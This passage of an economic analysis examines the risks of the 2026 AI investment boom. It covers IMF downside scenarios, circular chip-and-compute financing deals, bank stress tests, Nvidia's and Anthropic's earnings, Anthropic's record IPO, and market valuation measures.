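| January 2026 | World growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 | World output 0.3% higher in 2026 |
| April 2026 | World output 1.2% lower in 2026, including trouble in bond markets | World growth about 0.3 points higher in the near term |
| October 2026 | World growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 | World output 0.6% higher by 2029 |

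The 0.6 percent comes from the China Securities Journal (中国证券报) article *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), and the 1.3 points from Phoenix. Some other press accounts said that world output would be 1.1 percent below the main forecast by 2028. The 1.3 and 1.1 figures can both be right, because the first describes growth and the second the level of output. For example, if the boom lasted a little longer than expected, output might be 0.2 percent above the forecast in 2027. If the boom then collapsed and left output 1.1 percent below the forecast in 2028, growth that year would be 1.3 points lower than forecast.

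Either way, the loss would be serious. The IMF expected growth of 3.4 percent in 2027. If growth in 2028 would otherwise have been similar, a loss of 1.3 points would reduce it to about 2.1 percent, below the roughly 2.5 percent of 2001.

The estimate is about three times as large as January's, which left out a separate slump in technology investment. The fairest comparison is with the parts of April's scenario that dealt with investment, share prices and company borrowing costs, which together lowered world output by 0.8 to 1 percent. The IMF staff seem to have moved bond market trouble into a different scenario in October, so the estimated harm from AI alone had probably grown slightly since April.

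They also stressed that the bust was not a forecast, and they did not say which scenario was most likely. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, however, thought some turbulence was unavoidable even if AI eventually delivered, because people tend to expect too much from a new technology at first and too little later. She said an AI slowdown "would be felt across the world", according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026).

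The supply-shortage scenario is close to what Gourinchas described in October 2025, when he said the boom was adding to spending before it added to output. A year later, IMF staff wrote that chips, data centers, power plants and cooling systems were already increasing demand for land, energy and skilled workers. If this kept pushing up inflation, they thought central banks might have to tighten policy further.

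Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, was more optimistic. He said in Bangkok that week that AI might be the most far-reaching economic change of his lifetime. He expected it to expand what the economy could produce without necessarily raising inflation, though there might be bumps in the short run. He and the IMF differ less about AI's eventual effect than about how soon it will come. Timing matters to a central bank because it has to set interest rates now. If the extra output arrives five years after the extra spending, a bank that counts on it too early will have years of high inflation.

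### Fourteen circular deals

IMF staff had warned in January that circular deals made it harder to tell who owned what. In October, Vamvakidis and Wu of the IMF reported that 14 such deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt. In exchange, the companies receiving the money had promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue, for example by committing to buy chips or rent computing power.

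They had therefore promised to spend almost $1.50 for every dollar they received. Even if they used all the money to keep those promises, they would still need about $450 billion from their own customers or new investors.

A single imaginary deal in the same proportions shows how the losses could add up. A chipmaker invests $30 in an AI developer, lenders provide $65, and the developer promises to buy $140 of chips. Then the developer's customers spend less than it hoped, and it can afford only $70 of chips:

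- The chipmaker loses half the revenue it was counting on.
- Its $30 stake in the developer is worth much less.
- The lenders are owed $65 by a company in trouble, and any chips they hold as collateral have lost value because demand for computing has dropped.

These are probably the three blows Wu meant by a "triple whammy", as Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*. An ordinary supplier that loses a customer suffers only the first. The chipmaker's own shares might then fall, leaving it less able to rescue the developer with more money.

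Landymore (2026) writes in *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* that Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI and provide another $105 billion toward a data center for it. The total of $135 billion, compared with $6.3 billion for Nvidia's 2025 promise to CoreWeave, is more than Nvidia's quarterly revenue. A failure at OpenAI could therefore do real damage to Nvidia even if the payments are spread over several years.

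But Landymore's headline goes further than the IMF did. The 14 deals involved $650 billion of debt, while Noam counted more than $1 trillion in the telecom industry after the dot-com crash. The world economy has also more than tripled in dollars since then, so relative to world output, the debt in these deals was about a fifth of the telecom industry's. AI companies had also borrowed a great deal outside these deals, but companies with large profits owed much of that debt.

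The $1.4 trillion covers many years, and some contracts may let the buyer delay or cancel. If the purchases were spread evenly over seven years, they would come to $200 billion a year, less than half of Nvidia's annual rate of sales by late 2026.

In mid-November the IMF put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth*. That was up slightly from the $950 billion of equity and debt in the October review, with about the same share of debt.

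### Cash at the hyperscalers, and what banks could lose

Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that hyperscalers were increasingly borrowing, and that investors were also borrowing to buy AI shares. They thought this growing leverage could trigger a correction as well as worsen one. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell as soon as the price falls, because the lender demands more collateral.

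Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's, gave the usual answer to worries about the hyperscalers' debt, which is that the large ones entered this investment cycle with plenty of cash. She is right about where they started, and no telecom carrier of the late 1990s was in a comparable position.

But lenders can only use a cash reserve to judge how long a company can keep spending more than it earns. Amazon's free cash flow had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026. If a company with $80 billion in reserve spends $40 billion a year more than it brings in, it has two years before it must borrow to cover the whole gap. Sheth's point is therefore a good reason to expect the hyperscalers to repay their debts, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep buying chips at the current rate, which their suppliers depend on.

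The IMF also worries more about weaker borrowers than about the strongest ones. The hyperscalers' reserves protect those who lend to a small data center operator only if a hyperscaler has signed a lease at the site, as Meta did at Hyperion.

In October 2025 Gourinchas had seen no direct link between AI shares and the banks. A year later the IMF tested what would happen to banks if energy prices, inflation and bond yields all rose and AI shares led a fall in the market. 后 (2026) describes the test in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Most banks withstood the test, but banks with 22 percent of global banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

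This result is bad, but it isn't a forecast of bank failures. A bank below the limit usually has to raise money from shareholders or lend less, and if many banks lend less at once, healthy companies find it harder to borrow. The result also doesn't show how much of the damage came from AI, because the test combined several shocks, and high bond yields alone would hurt banks that own a lot of government bonds.

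Private credit funds could pass on losses less obviously, through the promises some have made to lend companies money on demand, up to an agreed limit. In a crisis, many borrowers would ask for the money at once, as companies did in the spring of 2020, when they feared they would lose access to credit. A fund whose own money is tied up in five-year loans would then have to find cash quickly, and might stop lending to other borrowers to do so.

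The IMF's main proposal was to make banks hold more capital against loans to AI companies and private credit funds, and to limit how much they can lend to those sectors. Such a limit works even if nobody can predict when a correction will come. It is less effective for lenders that are not banks, which now provide much of the money.

### More than $10 trillion by 2032

Adrian and Gourinchas had compared technology investment up to 2025 with its level in the dot-com years and found the two broadly similar. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, whose work for Brookings describes the Hyperion deal, projected that the United States would spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, Phoenix reports. He considered this a larger buildout than the railways, the electricity grid or the internet.

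This is more than four times the 0.8 percent of GDP a year that he gives for telecom and fiber in the dot-com era, but the comparison overstates the difference a little. The telecom figure leaves out the computers and software that other companies bought in the same years, whereas most of the cost of an AI data center is computing equipment. Doms's figures put all technology investment at about 3.9 percent of GDP in 2000. But that was the country's total at the peak, and much of it would have happened without the internet. An average of 3.6 percent over seven years for one use of computers would still be extraordinary.

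The $10 trillion is also a projection, and most of it had not been spent by the end of 2026. It averages about $1.4 trillion a year over seven years. The largest companies planned to spend about $665 billion in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP, which is less than half that average. To reach the total, spending would have to average about $1.6 trillion a year over the next six years.

Electricity supply is another reason for doubt. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate for an AI campus works out at $41 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the $10 trillion would pay for about 240 gigawatts if all of it went into new campuses, which is around half of average US power use today. The real number would be lower because part of the money would go on replacing old chips and building power plants. Even so, utilities seem unlikely to connect even half of the 240 gigawatts by 2032.

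Shortages of power or chips would not necessarily be bad for investors, because they would slow overbuilding by AI companies. The telecom companies faced no such physical limit and laid far too much cable. But AI companies could sign contracts and borrow on the assumption that they will get the power and chips they need, and then have to pay interest on half-empty buildings.

### What Nvidia and Anthropic earned

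Earnings had improved more than almost anyone expected in January. On November 17 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 percent of the revenue came from data centers.

By November Nvidia was earning profits at an annual rate of about $260 billion. Its January market value of $4.5 trillion was about 17 times that rate, well below the 25 times it would have been had earnings reached only $180 billion. Cisco's shareholders had hoped for similar earnings growth in 2000, but a year later the company was losing money. The January argument that AI shares had real profits behind them turned out to be too cautious on this point.

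Nvidia's profit margin had also risen, from 53 cents per dollar of revenue to 56. So the growth did not come from selling chips cheaply, and competition had not yet hurt the company. Nvidia's results are weaker evidence of whether its customers were making money, since most of the chips still went to a few very large buyers.

Anthropic's accounts are more informative about that, because the company buys computing power and sells AI to businesses and the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It lost $567 million before interest and other financial items, after an operating profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that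 investors could convert into shares. When a company's shares become more valuable, so does the right to convert, and the company records the increase as a loss although it pays out no cash.

Anthropic's operating loss was about 3 percent of revenue, a far smaller share than the dot-coms lost. Unlike Pets.com, Anthropic had a large business and could probably have made a profit by growing more slowly. But its growth was already slowing, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

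Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion. Spread over ten years, the commitments would come to around $90 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow by at least a third to cover them, before paying staff. That looks achievable for a company whose revenue grew 47 percent in a quarter. But if customers stopped increasing their spending, revenue would fall short of the commitments.

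These commitments are expected income for cloud companies and chipmakers, so part of their future revenue depends on Anthropic's sales continuing to rise, just as telecom equipment makers' sales once depended on carriers' forecasts of internet traffic. The strong earnings in 2026 were real, but investors should not treat Anthropic's sales and its suppliers' profits as independent pieces of good news.

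### An AI developer joins the stock market

In January, Adrian and Gourinchas worried that important AI companies were borrowing without being publicly listed. Anthropic, one of the largest of these companies, went public on November 19. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

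Anthropic's listing reduced one of the dangers. The company now has to publish its results every quarter, and outsiders learned of the $895 billion in commitments from the documents for the share sale. Lenders can also watch the share price, which may show signs of trouble. Anthropic never has to repay the $81 billion it raised from shareholders. If it fails, they will lose their money, but it will not owe that money to banks.

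The sale would cover only about 9 percent of the commitments, though. The rest has to come from customers, further share sales or debt.

It is unclear whether the 17 percent first-day rise was a sign of the "frothiness" that Gourinchas had not yet seen in January. A rise of that size is ordinary. In 1999 the average newly listed American company gained about 70 percent on its first day, according to the economist Jay Ritter, who collects data on these sales. But very large offerings usually jump less than small ones, and on a company of this size 17 percent was worth about $250 billion.

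Trading after the offering looked more like 1999. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune, and by December 4 they stood about 45 percent above it. That price valued Anthropic at around $2.2 trillion, a rise of some $700 billion in less than two weeks, though little had changed in its business. One likely reason for the swings is that only about 5 percent of the company was sold in the offering. When few shares are available, fairly few eager or frightened investors can move the price a long way.

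| | Market value | Yearly revenue | Price ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | $555 billion | $18.9 billion | 29 |
| Nvidia, January 2026 | $4.5 trillion | $187 billion | 24 |
| Anthropic, December 4, 2026 | about $2.2 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) | about 32 |

Investors were paying more for each dollar of Anthropic's sales than they had paid for Cisco's at the dot-com peak, even though Cisco made a profit. But Anthropic's revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, whereas Cisco's grew by about half in its best year of the boom. If Anthropic's revenue triples again while its share price stays the same, its price-to-sales ratio drops to about 11. The price makes sense only if growth like that continues and eventually produces large profits.

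The listing also makes the stock market look more expensive on one measure. Adding $2.2 trillion to the value of listed shares raises the ratio of market value to GDP by about 7 percentage points, even though investors already owned the company. Some of the ratio's rise during 2026 therefore reflects shares moving to the public market rather than greater optimism. But the listing does mean that ordinary savers can now lose money directly on an AI developer.

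### October's fall in chip shares, and the price of the whole market

During the week of the Bangkok meetings, chip shares fell because investors worried about rising borrowing costs and doubted that AI developers could make enough money. According to Phoenix, the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies also lost value, and two Australian data center companies postponed their share sales, blaming volatile markets.

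This was much closer to the correction Gourinchas had described in January than the spring fall had been, because that fall began with a war and an oil shortage. It also showed how a loss of confidence could spread. The Australian companies had nothing to do with American chip shares, but they needed investors' money just as confidence was falling. The IMF considered smaller data center companies fragile because they can't pay for their buildings with profits made elsewhere.

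The doubts were too brief to test the rest of the argument. Five weeks later, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. They had evidently not turned against AI as a whole, though they may have become choosier about which companies to fund.

The market as a whole was cheaper than in January by some measures and more expensive by others. The IMF reportedly thought that profits at the leading AI companies had eased the pressure on their valuations. The rise in analysts' forecasts for S&P 500 earnings growth in 2026, from 15 percent in January to 33 percent by mid-November, supports this view. Shares could therefore have risen by about 16 percent since January without becoming more expensive relative to forecast 2026 earnings.

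CAPE was less reassuring, having risen from 10 percent below its dot-com peak in January to close to that record by August. It will have overstated the danger if 2026's profits last, but if they turn out to be a peak, as Grantham would expect, the price-earnings ratio based on them will have understated it.

Yields on ten-year government bonds had also risen sharply around the world since the war began. Investors expected higher inflation and tighter policy, and they wanted more compensation for lending to heavily indebted governments. The comparison uses yields after expected inflation, so the part of the rise that reflects higher expected inflation does not affect it. In January, the yield on shares relative to bonds was still about two percentage points higher than at the dot-com peak. Each rise of one percentage point in real bond yields would remove about half of that advantage.

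The AI companies' own borrowing may have been making this problem slightly worse. IMF staff noted that the surge in AI-related bonds might be competing with government bonds for the same investors. If so, more borrowing by the hyperscalers raises interest rates for everyone, which reduces what investors will pay today for profits that AI may earn in the 2030s.
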